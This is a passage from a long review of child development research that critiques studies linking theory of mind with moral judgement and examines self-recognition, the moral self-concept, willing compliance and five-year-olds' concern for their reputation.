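| It is wrong even if nobody ever said so | No | Yes, negatively at first and then positively |
| It is wrong even if all the teachers allow it | No | Yes, negatively, in both periods |
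| It is wrong at home or at another school | No | No |
| The child should get in trouble | No | Yes, in the first six months, with less punishment |

Smetana and her co-authors took this as evidence that the two abilities influence each other. They combined results from two different sets of moral judgements, one that predicted theory of mind and another that theory of mind predicted. No single judgement was linked to theory of mind in both directions, although the researchers had expected this for three of the criteria.

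The negative paths also don't fit the idea that theory of mind makes moral judgement more mature. Children with a better understanding of minds were later more likely to say that hitting would be fine if all the teachers agreed to allow it, which social domain theory counts as a less moral answer. The researchers suggest that children who have just learned that people can act for various reasons apply the idea too widely for a while, even to plain cases of hitting. These children may instead have taken the question more seriously and assumed that the teachers must know something they didn't. Most children still condemned the acts.

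The individual paths are hard to trust. The six models have four cross-lagged paths each, so about one of the 24 would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Eight were significant, which is well above that, but all six models use the same theory-of-mind scores, so one unusual set of scores could produce several significant paths.

The moral questions were also too easy. On the second visit, the average score for whether the acts were OK was 0.96 out of 1. With 70 children each answering questions about four acts, roughly 11 of the 280 answers differed from the rest. The finding that this judgement predicted later theory of mind therefore depends on the few children who gave those answers.

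Finally, the two abilities were only weakly related on any one visit. Of the 18 correlations between theory of mind and a moral judgement from the same visit, 16 were smaller than 0.25 in size. The simple correlations behind most of the eight paths are also weak. For the path that changed sign, they are −0.19 and 0.01, so the later positive path appears only after statistical adjustment. Three paths have stronger support. Children's judgement that an act is wrong even if the teacher doesn't see it correlated at 0.36 with their theory of mind six months later. Theory of mind correlated at −0.33 and −0.45 with later judgements that an act stays wrong even if the teachers allow it.

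For the teacher who doesn't see, theory of mind on the first visit correlated at 0.40 with children's judgement a year later. This correlation is stronger than the one that supports the opposite direction, but the model did not test this link because it included only paths from one visit to the next.

### How a common cause can look like mutual influence

Smetana and her co-authors did not measure language, and they acknowledge that it could explain some of their results. Children with better language do better on false-belief tasks, and at two or three they are also better at telling moral rules from conventions. The researchers thought language was unlikely to explain everything, particularly the links in both directions. But links in both directions are only weak evidence against a language explanation, as a simple example shows.

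Suppose that theory of mind and moral judgement never affect each other, and that every test is just a rough measure of language ability. Language correlates at 0.7 with each score, and children keep the same rank in language from one visit to the next. Any two scores then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, including a child's earlier and later scores on theory of mind. Now predict later theory of mind from both earlier scores, with weight *c* for earlier theory of mind and *d* for earlier moral judgement. The best weights satisfy:

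*c* + 0.49*d* = 0.49

0.49*c* + *d* = 0.49

The two equations are symmetrical, so the weights are equal:

*c* = *d* = 0.49 / 1.49 ≈ 0.33

Moral judgement contributes nothing to later theory of mind here, but it appears to contribute as much as earlier theory of mind does. This happens because the earlier theory-of-mind score is an imprecise measure of language, and the moral score is a second measure of language. The same happens in reverse when predicting later moral judgement, so the model would seem to show that each ability influences the other. With 70 children, a weight of 0.33 would usually be statistically significant.

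Good language skills should raise scores for both theory of mind and moral judgement, so they could well explain the positive paths in Smetana's results, including all three from moral judgement to theory of mind. They cannot easily explain why children who understood minds better gave fewer moral answers about what teachers could allow.

Adjusting for language ability helps less than one might expect. In *The relationship between theory of mind and moral sensitivity*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested 130 Chinese four- and five-year-olds on false-belief tasks and asked them about situations such as one child punching another. The two scores still correlated after the researchers adjusted for verbal IQ and gender. But in the imaginary example, adjusting for a language test as imprecise as the other tests would still leave a correlation of 0.33 between theory of mind and moral judgement.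 Only a perfect measure of language would reduce it to zero. Du and colleagues also tested each child only once, so their results can't show which ability came first.

A better method is to compare each child with himself or herself. Suppose Ana usually passes four theory-of-mind tasks and Ben usually passes two, after allowing for the improvement that all children make with age. That difference could come from language, parents or anything else that stays the same. The useful question is whether Ana does better than usual on theory of mind after a visit on which her moral judgements were better than usual. Statisticians can split every score into the child's usual level and a temporary departure from it, and then apply the cross-lagged equations only to the departures:

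*t*₂ = *c*·*t*₁ + *d*·*m*₁ + error

*m*₂ = *a*·*m*₁ + *b*·*t*₁ + error

Here *t* and *m* are how far a child is above or below her usual level. In the language example, language ability is part of each child's usual level, so the departures from that level are just noise, and *b* and *d* come out at zero. The method needs at least three visits to the same children, and in practice many children, because the departures are much smaller and noisier than the differences between Ana and Ben. It also can't rule out a common cause that changes over time. If Ana starts at a new preschool where teachers talk a lot about feelings, both of her scores may rise, one sooner than the other.

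Smetana and her co-authors had three visits, the minimum for separating the two kinds of difference, but they used the ordinary model, which mixes them. With 70 children and moral scores close to the maximum, separating them would probably have left too little information to conclude much.

### What early understanding predicts later

*The relationship between theory of mind and children's moral judgment* (Seucan and Visu-Petra, 2023) reviewed 20 studies of typically developing and autistic children. Most reported a link between theory of mind and moral judgement, but only two followed the same children over time. One was Smetana's. In the other, Seucan and colleagues (2024) tested 92 children aged three to five, then again 15 months later. Children with better theory of mind judged a character's intentions more accurately, even after accounting for inhibitory control, the ability to hold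 back an obvious response. Children who better understood other people's emotions made better judgements of both intention and punishment, whereas theory of mind was linked only to judgements of intention. These associations don't show which ability influenced which.

Some studies have found no link. *Children's Interpretive Understanding, Moral Judgments, and Emotion Attributions* (Malti, Gasser and Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger, 2010) looked at a later step in theory of mind, the understanding that two people can interpret the same information differently, and found that it was unrelated to children's moral judgements.

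A longer study, *Theory of mind and emotion understanding predict moral development in early childhood* (Lane, Wellman and colleagues, 2010), gives more detail about what theory of mind might contribute. It tested 128 children at about three and a half and again two years later. At the first visit the children did eight false-belief tasks and identified how a puppet felt in various situations. At the second they heard three dilemmas in which a character's own needs conflict with someone else's. In one, Mark is hurrying to a friend's birthday party when a boy who has fallen and hurt his leg asks him to fetch the boy's parents. The experimenter asked what Mark should do and why, and then whether the child could think of a reason for doing the opposite.

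In 77% of their answers, the children said that the character should help. Their understanding of beliefs or emotions, at either age, did not predict their decisions. Their inhibitory control did, perhaps because a child has to set aside the attraction of the party.

Theory of mind did predict the reasons children gave. Those who had understood false beliefs better at three and a half were more likely at five and a half to mention somebody's feelings, for example that the hurt boy was probably sad, and less likely to say only that helping is nice. Children who had understood emotions better mentioned physical needs more often, such as the boy's injury. These links were small. The correlation between early false-belief understanding and mentioning feelings was 0.19, which means that early understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in mentioning feelings. Adjusting for IQ and inhibitory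 control made little difference.

Lane and his co-authors also report that the links appeared when they included reasons children could think of on the other side, but largely disappeared when they counted only the reasons children gave for their own decision. Understanding minds may therefore help a child see more of what is at stake in a dilemma without changing what the child thinks Mark should do. The researchers add that knowing what others feel will affect a child's moral reasoning only if the child also cares about those feelings.

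The two-year gap makes it less likely that children did well on both kinds of test just because they were having a good day. But the researchers measured moral reasoning only at the second visit, so nobody can check whether the children already differed in it at the first. Those who gave thoughtful reasons at five and a half may already have been more thoughtful about moral questions at three and a half, and that may have helped them with the false-belief tasks.

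### Changing one and watching the other

An experiment that assigns children to training at random avoids the problem of a common cause. *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* (2016) reports one with children aged five to eight, who judged cartoons of accidental harm before and after brief training. The children relied more on intentions after being told not to focus too much on the consequences, but not after training that drew their attention to what the character was thinking. This suggests that they already understood the characters' intentions well enough and mainly needed to hold back their reaction to the damage. But the training was short and the children were fairly old, so the result is weak evidence about how months of learning about beliefs would affect a three-year-old's moral judgement. Longer training in theory of mind does lead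 some children to start lying, but this shows an effect on behaviour rather than on moral judgement.

Proft and Rakoczy's fertiliser experiment gives more support to the idea that understanding minds changes moral judgement. Changing what five-year-olds understood about Maja's intention changed their moral verdict. But the experimenter supplied that understanding, and only for that story.

There is good evidence that by about five, children's understanding of a person's intentions can affect how they judge that person. The evidence that growth in theory of mind drives moral development over months or years is much weaker, because it consists mainly of small correlations that language or upbringing could explain. In the other direction, the side-effect experiments show that moral judgement can affect a child's view of whether a particular act was intentional, but the evidence about development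 comes mostly from three paths in one study of 70 children. Mutual influence remains plausible, since children do much of their thinking about other minds during quarrels over who hit whom, but researchers have not yet shown that either ability changes how the other develops.

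## How does a child form a concept of itself, and when do values become part of it?

The boy who threw away the cupcake can think of himself as a helper or a bad child only if his self-concept includes being good or bad. Children begin to recognise their own bodies in a mirror in their second year, but take several more years to be able to say what kind of person they are. By then they have been helping, obeying and misbehaving for a long time, so their idea of themselves as good or bad could be a cause of their behaviour, a result of it, or both.

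### The mirror test

To find out whether a child recognises itself, psychologists secretly put a mark on its face and show it a mirror. *Just Before I Recognize Myself* traces the method to Gordon Gallup, who put a red spot on the foreheads of chimpanzees, and to Amsterdam, who in 1972 had mothers put rouge on their infants' noses. It usually goes as follows:

1. The child looks in the mirror with a clean face.
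2. The experimenter covers the mirror, and an adult puts a dot on the child's nose without the child noticing.
3. The experimenter uncovers the mirror and watches whether the child touches the dot on its own face.

A child can't easily see its own nose, so it can find the dot there only by recognizing the face in the mirror as its own. Children start to do this between about 18 and 24 months.

Their mood in front of the mirror changes too. *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life* (Rochat, 2003) describes babies who smile and coo at their reflection, and two-year-olds who freeze, tuck in their heads or hide their faces. Rochat thinks the two-year-olds have realised that the mirror shows them as other people see them. At about 18 months, children also start to distinguish between themselves and other people when they talk, which Rochat takes as indirect support for the mirror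 test.

The test works much less well in some places. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* cites research by Broesch and colleagues in which only two of 82 children in rural Kenya passed. *Whose body is it anyway?* reports lower pass rates in Vanuatu, and suggests that children may pay less attention to themselves in cultures where people define themselves through their relationships. There are simpler explanations. Some of these children may have had little experience of mirrors. To pass, a child also has to think the dot shouldn't be there and feel free to wipe it off in front of a stranger.

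Adults can react strangely to mirrors too. Rochat retells the anthropologist Edmund Carpenter's account of the Biami, an isolated people in Papua New Guinea who had presumably never used one. When Biami adults first saw themselves, they covered their mouths and stared at their reflections. Their reaction isn't evidence that they lacked a sense of who they were. Failing the mirror test likewise shows very little about whether a child has a concept of itself, though passing it is good evidence that the child recognises its own body.

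### From a body to a lasting self

*What is special about our own face?* notes that psychologists and philosophers have rejected the idea that self-consciousness is a single thing that a yes-or-no test can measure. Rochat divides it into levels, which he illustrates with what a child makes of a mirror:

| Level | Approximate age | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Confusion | Not the normal state even at birth | Taking a reflection for part of the room, as a bird does when it flies into a mirror |
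| 1. Differentiation | Birth | Responding differently to one's own touch and somebody else's |
| 2. Situation | 2 months | Relating one's own body to the people and things around it |
| 3. Identification | 18 months | Touching the mark seen in the mirror |
| 4. Permanence | 3 years | Recognising oneself in an older photograph or video |
| 5. Self-consciousness | 4 to 5 years | Thinking about how one appears to other people |

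The evidence for the early levels comes from what babies do with their bodies. Newborns turn their heads when something touches their cheek, and Rochat and Hespos found that day-old babies did so more for an experimenter's finger than for their own hand. Babies of four to six months reach for a toy less readily if reaching is more likely to topple them, either because they cannot yet sit steadily or because the experimenter has put weights on their wrists. So babies take account of their own bodies, but this doesn't require any beliefs about who or what they are.

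Recognising oneself in a mirror is closer to a self-concept, but that concept is shaky at first. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli filmed children with a large sticker on their heads. Three-year-olds reached for the sticker while watching themselves live, but not when they saw the same film three minutes later. One three-year-old who saw herself on a screen said it was Jennifer, with a sticker, and then asked why Jennifer was wearing her shirt. When asked who is on the screen, most children do not say "me" until they are four.

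This probably matters for the moral self. A child can be sorry about a cup she has just broken without thinking much about yesterday. To see herself as someone who usually shares, she has to connect what she does now with what she did on other days.

Rochat places the highest level of self-awareness, awareness of how others see oneself, at four or five. Yet toddlers seem embarrassed in front of mirrors at two or three, which suggests that they already care how they look to others. He says that how this early embarrassment relates to the later understanding is still largely a mystery. Much of his case for the highest level also rests on children's success at tasks about other people's beliefs, so his sequence isn't independent evidence that self-awareness and theory of mind develop together.

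### What preschoolers say about themselves

Once children can talk, psychologists can ask them what they are like. Susan Harter found that three- and four-year-olds answer with things anybody could see, such as the colour of their eyes, their pets, or how fast they can run. They rarely connect one fact with another. They also think very highly of themselves, partly because they don't yet separate what they can do from what they would like to be able to do. Children don't commonly describe themselves by general traits, such as being honest or kind, until their school years.

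William Damon and Daniel Hart argued that young children already say some things about their activities, relationships and feelings, so children do not begin with a purely physical self and discover a psychological one later. At first, each of these descriptions is an isolated label. Older children compare themselves with others, and adolescents increasingly organise their self-descriptions around beliefs and plans.

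How children describe themselves also depends on where they grow up. Qi Wang found that American children tended to describe their personal qualities very positively, while Chinese children spoke more modestly and referred more to their social roles. Some of the change that Harter describes may therefore reflect what children learn to say about themselves. Children with larger vocabularies also find open-ended questions easier to answer, and a four-year-old who never mentions being kind might agree that she is if asked directly.

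Researchers get around the vocabulary problem with puppets. In *I help, therefore, I am?* (Söldner and Paulus, 2024), one puppet says that it likes to share its toys and an identical puppet says that it doesn't. The experimenter asks the child, "What about you?", and then whether the child is a lot or only a little like the chosen puppet, which gives a score from 1 to 5. *Why be moral?* describes a longer version by Tobias Krettenauer and his colleagues, with 23 short videos. It includes unpleasant statements, such as liking to make other children angry, and children are sometimes asked to explain their choice.

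These puppet interviews measure what children believe about themselves, or at least what they are willing to say. They don't show whether those beliefs are accurate or whether the children care about them.

### Do children understand themselves and others in the same way?

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued in the 1890s that children's ideas of themselves and of other people grow out of each other. In his account, a child watches her father do something, copies him, and finds out what doing it feels like. She then assumes he feels the same when he does it. What she learns about him becomes part of her idea of herself, and vice versa.

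The philosopher George Herbert Mead thought that people acquire a self by adopting other people's attitudes towards them. A small child playing shop speaks first as the customer and then as the shopkeeper. In a team game, an older child has to keep everybody's part in mind and act on what the whole group expects. If Mead was right, a child cannot have a self-concept without some understanding of how other people see her.

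Some findings from infancy fit this view. *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy* reports that infants show better memory for things connected with someone else before they show it for things connected with themselves. *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict* reports that a toddler's new sense of self makes it harder to deal with another person's differing view. In that case, self-concept would be changing theory of mind, at first by making it more difficult. Both findings concern very early abilities, which are much more basic than thinking of oneself as honest.

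Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington made the idea testable for older children in 1988. They gave three- to five-year-olds objects that were not what they seemed, then asked each child what they had first thought and what another child would think. Children who got their own earlier belief wrong tended to get the other child's belief wrong too. Barreau (1999) describes a version of the crayon-box task in which a tube for Smarties sweets turns out to contain pencils. When asked what they first thought was inside, 70% of three-year-olds say pencils.

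Gopnik and Astington also asked children about appearance and reality, using objects such as a sponge that looks like a rock. Young children tend to say either that it looks like a sponge and is one, or that it looks like a rock and is one. Moll and Tomasello (2011) note that children who pass such tasks also tend to pass false-belief tasks, and that even extensive training does little to help three-year-olds. They see this as support for a major change in thinking between four and five, when children come to understand that one thing can be represented in different ways, by different people or by one person at different times. That would also explain why, in the studies that Wellman and colleagues pooled, young children did no better on questions about their own earlier beliefs than on questions about other people's.

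On the opposing view, which goes back to Descartes, people know their own minds directly but have to infer what others think. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich defend a modern version, in which one mental mechanism detects a person's own thoughts and another works out other people's. They cite tasks in which children judge their own mental states more accurately than other people's. In a 1988 experiment by Wimmer, Hogrefe and Perner, many three-year-olds could say whether they themselves knew what was in a box, but not whether another child knew, even when that child had looked inside.

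The Smarties question is also a poor test of direct self-knowledge, because it asks about a belief that the child no longer holds. A child could know exactly what she thinks now and still forget what she thought a minute ago. Memory seems to be part of the difficulty. In an experiment by Mitchell and Lacohée, three-year-olds remembered their mistake better if they had posted a picture of what they expected to find before the experimenter opened the tube. But memory can't be the whole difficulty, since Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter found that three-year-olds were much better at recalling what they had pretended or seen a moment earlier than what they had believed.

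Asking a child about her current belief doesn't show whether she is thinking about that belief either. When she looks at the closed tube and says "Smarties", she may be thinking only about the tube. Rochat argues that a child who realises someone else is wrong must also realise that her own belief is right. But to see that Maxi is wrong about his chocolate, she only needs to know where the chocolate is, without thinking of this as something she believes.

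The best-supported conclusion is fairly narrow: children seem to learn at about the same age that their own beliefs and other people's can be false. They probably use the same concept for both. Bloom and German (2000) quote Wimmer and Weichbold's claim that before about four, children cannot attribute beliefs to themselves or anyone else. Even if that is true, most of what a three-year-old knows about herself doesn't require thinking about beliefs.

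### Willing and unwilling obedience

Small children learn much of what they know about right and wrong by being told to do things. Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, thought that two children could obey the same instruction for different reasons. She called it committed compliance when a child willingly adopts a parent's request as its own, and situational compliance when the child cooperates only while the parent keeps up the pressure.

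Her laboratory observes the difference in two everyday situations. A mother asks her child to put away toys after playing, which is a "do", or tells the child to leave some attractive toys on a shelf alone, which is a "don't". Observers then score short stretches of video for behaviour like this:

| | Putting toys away | Leaving toys on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Committed compliance | Keeps tidying eagerly with no reminders | Looks at the toys, then turns away unprompted, perhaps saying "don't touch" |
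| Situational compliance | Tidies when told, and stops when the mother stops asking | Stays away while the mother repeats the rule, and soon drifts back |

Researchers test whether the child has internalised the rule, or adopted it as its own, by having the mother leave the room and filming what the child does. Nobody is there to say no, though the child may still suspect that somebody will find out.

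Kochanska and Aksan observed about 100 children as toddlers and again at preschool age in *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*. Toddlers' committed compliance, meaning that they obeyed willingly, predicted how well they followed rules later, while situational compliance, which is less willing, did not. Committed compliance appears as early as 13 to 15 months. Among 108 children of that age, it was more common in response to a "don't" than to a "do", and girls showed more of it than boys.

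Something else could still cause both the willingness and the later good behaviour. The researchers found that toddlers who shared more happy moments with their mothers also scored higher on some measures of internalisation at preschool age. Children who are good at controlling their impulses also tend to show more committed compliance, and the same self-control would help a child left alone with forbidden toys to resist them.

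Kochanska suggested that the moral self connects early compliance to later conduct. A child who often tidies up willingly may come to think of herself as someone who does as she should, and then try to live up to that. Kochanska tested this in *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization* (2002) with a mediation analysis, the method that Cushman and colleagues used for naughtiness and punishment. If she was right, children's answers about themselves should statistically account for the link between earlier compliance and later conduct. They did so only for boys, and only for compliance with a "don't". The theory doesn't predict this difference between boys and girls. Girls tend to show more committed compliance, so they may have varied too little for the analysis to detect a link, but that is a guess made after the fact.

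A later study by Kochanska's group (2010) followed about 100 children for longer. The researchers recorded how well the children obeyed each parent's rules when alone at 25, 38 and 52 months, interviewed them about their moral selves at 67 months, and asked parents and teachers about their behaviour at 80 months. Children who had obeyed the rules better were more competent and better behaved at 80 months, and their view of themselves appeared to explain part of this link.

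The order of measurement is a strength of that study but also a limitation, because the children may already have had a moral self before anyone asked about it at 52 months. Kochanska and Aksan, in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, treat moral emotions such as guilt as part of conscience, alongside conduct. A child who feels bad after breaking a rule has a reason to behave regardless of what she tells the puppets.

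### Does the moral self lead or follow?

There are good theoretical reasons to expect that children's behavior shapes their self-concept, that their self-concept shapes their behavior, or both. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people often learn what they are like by noticing what they do, so a child who shares a lot will come to see herself as generous. Augusto Blasi argued that people who see themselves as moral feel uncomfortable when they act otherwise, and that this discomfort keeps them to their standards.

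Earlier studies had found that preschoolers who describe themselves as more helpful tend to behave more helpfully. Natalie Christner, Regina Sticker, Markus Paulus and their colleagues in Munich did much of this research, but most of the studies tested each child only once. Söldner and Paulus followed children over time, seeing them at average ages of 4.2, 5.4 and 7.0 years, with between 104 and 133 children at each visit. They published their hypotheses and methods before analyzing the data, which makes it harder to report only the favorable results.

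At each visit, the children answered the puppets' questions about helping, sharing and comforting, and the experimenter gave them a chance to do each:

- For helping, she knocked something over, such as a box of pencils, and pretended not to notice.
- For sharing, the child could give up to four stickers, rubbers or stamps to an absent child.
- For comforting, she pretended to hurt herself and complained of the pain for up to a minute.

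Children's self-concept and behaviour often changed quite differently. Between the first visit and the last, their average score for seeing themselves as comforting rose from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 5, but their actual comforting hardly changed, from 3.1 to 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Four-year-olds gave themselves 3.8 out of 5 for sharing, then gave away on average about one of their four stickers. This fits Harter's finding that young children have a very rosy view of themselves.

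Most of the children's moral self-concept scores weren't stable either. The overall score correlated at 0.22 between the first two visits, at 0.12 between the second and third, and at about zero between the first and third. The answers about helping, sharing and comforting formed clearly separate groups at age five but not at four. In a different study of children in this age range, Gniewosz and colleagues found more stability in how children saw their own helping and comforting, so it isn't clear how changeable the moral self is.

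To look for influence over time, Söldner and Paulus used a cross-lagged model like the one for theory of mind and moral judgement, with self-concept and behaviour in their place. There were no significant links between visits for helping or sharing. For comforting there were three:

- More comforting at four predicted a less comforting self-concept at five (−0.16).
- More comforting at five predicted a more comforting self-concept at seven (0.21).
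- A more comforting self-concept at five predicted more comforting at seven (0.25).

The two later links fit the idea that self-concept and behaviour strengthen each other, but the first runs in the opposite direction. Söldner and Paulus suggest that the pandemic may have made four-year-olds reluctant to go near an injured stranger, so that the comforting test measured something else that year. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result. Three significant links out of 12 possible ones between visits are more than chance would usually produce, though not enough to settle whether self-concept or behaviour comes first.

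The behaviour measures also give the moral self little to predict. Helping at one visit was almost unrelated to helping at the next, with correlations below 0.07. The observers agreed well about what each child did, so the problem is that one spilled box of pencils is a poor sample of how helpful a child is. An approximate formula shows how much this matters:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

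Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. Suppose the true correlation between a child's self-concept and general helpfulness is 0.5, the interview has a reliability of 0.5, and a single helping task has a reliability of 0.2. The observed correlation would be about 0.16. With 130 children, a correlation has to be at least about 0.17 to be statistically significant, so a study like this could easily miss a substantial link. Several helping tasks on different days would be a fairer test.

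Other recent studies differ on whether moral self-concept shapes behaviour or the reverse. In *Multidimensional profiles of Head Start preschoolers' moral self-concept* (2024), which studied children in an American preschool programme for low-income families, moral self-concept predicted children's later aggression but not their aggression at the time. If children simply inferred their self-concept from their own behaviour, it should have been related to their current aggression. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Moral self-concept in kindergarten predicts better social skills in early school years*, reports a longitudinal study in which moral self-concept and social and emotional skills each predicted the other.

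An experiment by Chernyak and Kushnir (2013) gives better evidence that conduct can come first. Preschoolers chose whether to share something, and for some of them sharing meant giving up a worthwhile alternative. Most children shared regardless of the alternative, but those who had given up a worthwhile one later shared more with somebody new. Chernyak and Kushnir think that a child who voluntarily gives up something she wanted concludes that she likes to share. They observed the change in behaviour but only inferred the change in self-concept.

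### Helping and being a helper

If a child's self-concept affects her behaviour, changing how she thinks of herself should change what she does. In *"Helping" versus "being a helper"*, Bryan, Master and Walton (2014) tried to do this by changing one word, in two experiments with 149 children aged three to six. An adult talked to some children about helping (for example, "Some children choose to help") and to others about being helpers. A comparison group heard nothing about helping.

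While the children then played with toys, the adult gave them four chances to stop and help, for instance by opening a container or picking up spilled crayons (UC San Diego, *Want a Young Child to "Help" or "Be a Helper"?*). Those who had heard about helpers helped significantly more than either other group. Talking about helping made no difference compared with not mentioning it.

Bryan and his co-authors think that a noun makes an action seem part of who someone is. "Helper" sounds like a kind of person, and most children want to be that kind. The children may instead have taken the word as a hint about what the adult wanted, and hoped to please her. The researchers partly addressed this by showing the same effect with a new adult who had not used the word, but they did not measure whether the children saw themselves differently. Each experiment had three groups, so if the groups were equal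 in size, each had only about 25 children.

The wording can also make children help less. Foster-Hanson, Cimpian and colleagues (2018), in *Asking Children to "Be Helpers" Can Backfire After Setbacks*, tested 139 four- and five-year-olds in two studies. In the first, children acted out scenes in which they succeeded or failed at helping, such as by pouring milk or spilling it. After the failures, children asked to "be helpers" had a more negative attitude to helping than children asked to "help".

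In the second study, children experienced real failures. *Growth mindset doesn't only apply to learning* (Young, 2018) describes a box with a loose bottom, which dropped ping-pong balls across the floor when a child tried to put it away, and a toy truck that fell to pieces. The experimenter showed no annoyance. Afterwards, the "helpers" were less likely to help with two tasks that took some effort, such as putting away bricks in another part of the room. They were more likely to help with an easy one, picking up crayons that they could then use. Young suggests that picking up the crayons was a quick way to feel like a helper again.

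Children who had been asked to be helpers and then refused both of the harder tasks also rated their own helping lower than other children who refused. This is more direct evidence about self-concept than the original experiments offered. A child who sees helping as part of who they are, rather than just something they do, may count an accident like a spilled box against themselves, so the boy with the cupcake might have been better off if nobody had called him a helper.

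Foster-Hanson and colleagues did not contradict the original result, because the children in their second study had all just failed at something. Together, the experiments suggest that by the age of four or five, presenting a moral quality as part of a child's identity can affect what the child does in the next few minutes. They can't show that it changes the child's values for longer. Thinking about themselves also doesn't make children kinder in general. In *Thinking of me*, Weltzien, Marsh and Hood (2018) found that seven- and eight-year-olds shared and helped less after an interview about themselves than after one about their friends. The effect of thinking about themselves seems to depend on whether those thoughts include being good.

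### Whether values come first

There is little evidence that children start life with values as part of their self-concept. Newborns have no self-concept, and the large study in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* found no preference for helpers, which might have been an early form of a moral value.

Children start to behave well before they can think of themselves as good. At 13 to 15 months, when few would touch a mark on their own face after seeing it in a mirror, some already comply willingly with a parent's "don't". They begin to help people between the ages of one and two. Söldner and Paulus point out that children form an explicit picture of themselves as moral several years later, because this requires language and some memory of their own past.

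Children start to acquire values before their self-concept is fully formed. By their third birthday, they feel guilty about their own misbehaviour, though they may still be unsure whether the girl in the video is them. By four or five, they can tell a puppet that they like to share, but their answer may be different a year later. Children seem to form their self-concept partly from what they have already done and what people have said about it. The helper experiments suggest that this self-concept can then affect what they do next, but there isn't yet good evidence that it affects their moral development over years.

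## What changes when a child knows what others expect of it?

Children hear that they are helpful or naughty well before they would describe themselves that way, and they see how adults react to their behavior. Knowing what other people expect could help a child adopt their standards as her own. It could also teach her to behave well only while somebody is looking. These two effects look the same when a child is being watched, so psychologists compare what children do when watched with what they do alone.

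### Toddlers and the wrong button

Children react to success and failure by the age of two. Botto (2016), in *Infant's Emerging Sensitivity to Others' Evaluation*, describes a study by Stipek and colleagues in which 24-month-olds smiled and looked at the experimenter when they made a toy work, and looked away in embarrassment when they failed. But a child might be embarrassed about falling short of a standard even if nobody saw, so an experimenter has to vary whether the child is watched to find out whether being seen matters.

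Sara Botto and Philippe Rochat used a toy robot to test whether toddlers act differently when someone is watching. In their first experiment, with 49 children aged 14 to 24 months, the experimenter showed each child how to make the robot spin and flash with a remote control, then put the remote within the child's reach. For 30 seconds she watched the child with a neutral face, and for another 30 she turned aside and read a magazine. Children who could recognise themselves in a mirror pressed the button about eight times while she was reading and five times while she was watching. The children also looked more embarrassed when she was watching.

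The first experiment's result could be ordinary shyness, so the second gave the children something to be judged on. The experimenter used two remotes, saying "Isn't that great?" after one and "Oh no!" after the other. The 31 children, who were about 21 months old on average, pressed the approved button more when she was watching and the disapproved button more when she was reading. Another 20 children heard "Oh wow!" after both buttons and showed no such difference. Botto and Rochat published this experiment in 2018 as one of four studies, which Neuroscience News' *Toddlers Care What Others Think* describes. They concluded that children are sensitive to other people's evaluation by 24 months.

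Both differences in the second experiment were only just statistically significant. The experimenter's preference was arbitrary, so the children had no reason to share it. Those who pressed the disapproved button once she had turned away knew her opinion but had not adopted it. They may have held back while she watched just to avoid hearing "Oh no!" again, rather than because they cared what she thought of them.

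Botto had expected this sensitivity to depend on self-recognition. In the first experiment, only the children who passed the mirror test pressed less when watched, but they were also older. In the second, which took account of age, passing the test made no difference. The second experiment used a looser standard for passing, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a child can respond to being judged before she recognises her own face.

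### The missing star

By five, children behave differently in front of another child they hardly know. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, gave each of 96 five-year-olds a sheet with five shapes to cover with stickers. Half of the children did a stealing task, in which their envelope of stickers was missing the star. A second sheet had plenty of stars, but the experimenter said it was for a child who would play later. The other half did a helping task, in which they had a spare star and could keep it or leave it for the next child, who had none.

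The experimenter then left the room. Some children were alone, and others had an unfamiliar child about a year older sitting a metre and a half away. The older child watched while listening to an audiobook, so that the two would not talk.

Fourteen chimpanzees did a version with food. A chimpanzee could pull a rope to move food out of another's reach (stealing) or into it (helping), sometimes while a high-ranking male watched.

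| | Watched | Not watched |
|---|---|---|
| Children who stole | 4% of turns | 24% of turns |
| Children who helped | 28% | 11% |
| Chimpanzees that stole | 20% | 23% |
| Chimpanzees that helped | 34% | 36% |

Each group had 24 children with three turns each. In total, the children took about 17 stars when alone and three when watched. The difference in helping was not statistically reliable. Engelmann and colleagues argue that the children cared about their reputation, since the older child had no authority to punish them and the owner of the other stickers was absent. However, the older child could still have told an adult.

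The researchers suggest that concern for reputation may be unique to humans among primates. But the stealing tasks weren't equivalent, because a child who stole got a star she needed, while a chimpanzee that pulled the rope moved the food to where nobody could eat it. Chimpanzees do conceal things when they have something to gain. *The Motivation Behind Early Deception* (Guo, 2022) describes research in which a low-ranking chimpanzee avoided looking at a banana, which lured a dominant one towards a cucumber instead. Chimpanzees can therefore influence what others notice, even if they don't care about seeming good.

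An audience affects what children say as well as what they do. In an experiment by Haun and Tomasello that Botto describes, preschoolers had to choose which of three tigers was the same size as another. When most of their peers had given a wrong answer, the children tended to repeat it aloud, but not when they could point to their answer in private. Younger children may show similar effects. *Early Reputation Management* reports that three-year-olds were more generous after seeing pictures of eyes.

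### A good name

*Being honest won't pay* cites research in which children of about five cheated less after an adult told them they already had a good reputation. As with the word "helper", somebody else's description changed what the children did. They may have come to think of themselves as good and tried to live up to it, or they may have worried about losing their reputation if they were caught.

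Some five-year-olds clearly care about their reputation. In *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds* (Klafka and Liszkowski, 2021), 55 children decided in private how many stickers to give to a child they would never meet. Some gave away their own stickers and others their group's. Each child then had what seemed to be a live video call, but was in fact prerecorded, in which other children asked how many stickers the participant or the group had donated. On average, the participants claimed to have given more than they had, whether they were talking to members of their own group or of another.

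These children knew that others would think better of them for giving more, but they kept the stickers anyway and said they had given more than they had. Some may have believed what they said, since young children see themselves very favorably. Even so, the experiment shows why a child's account of her own generosity is poor evidence of her values.

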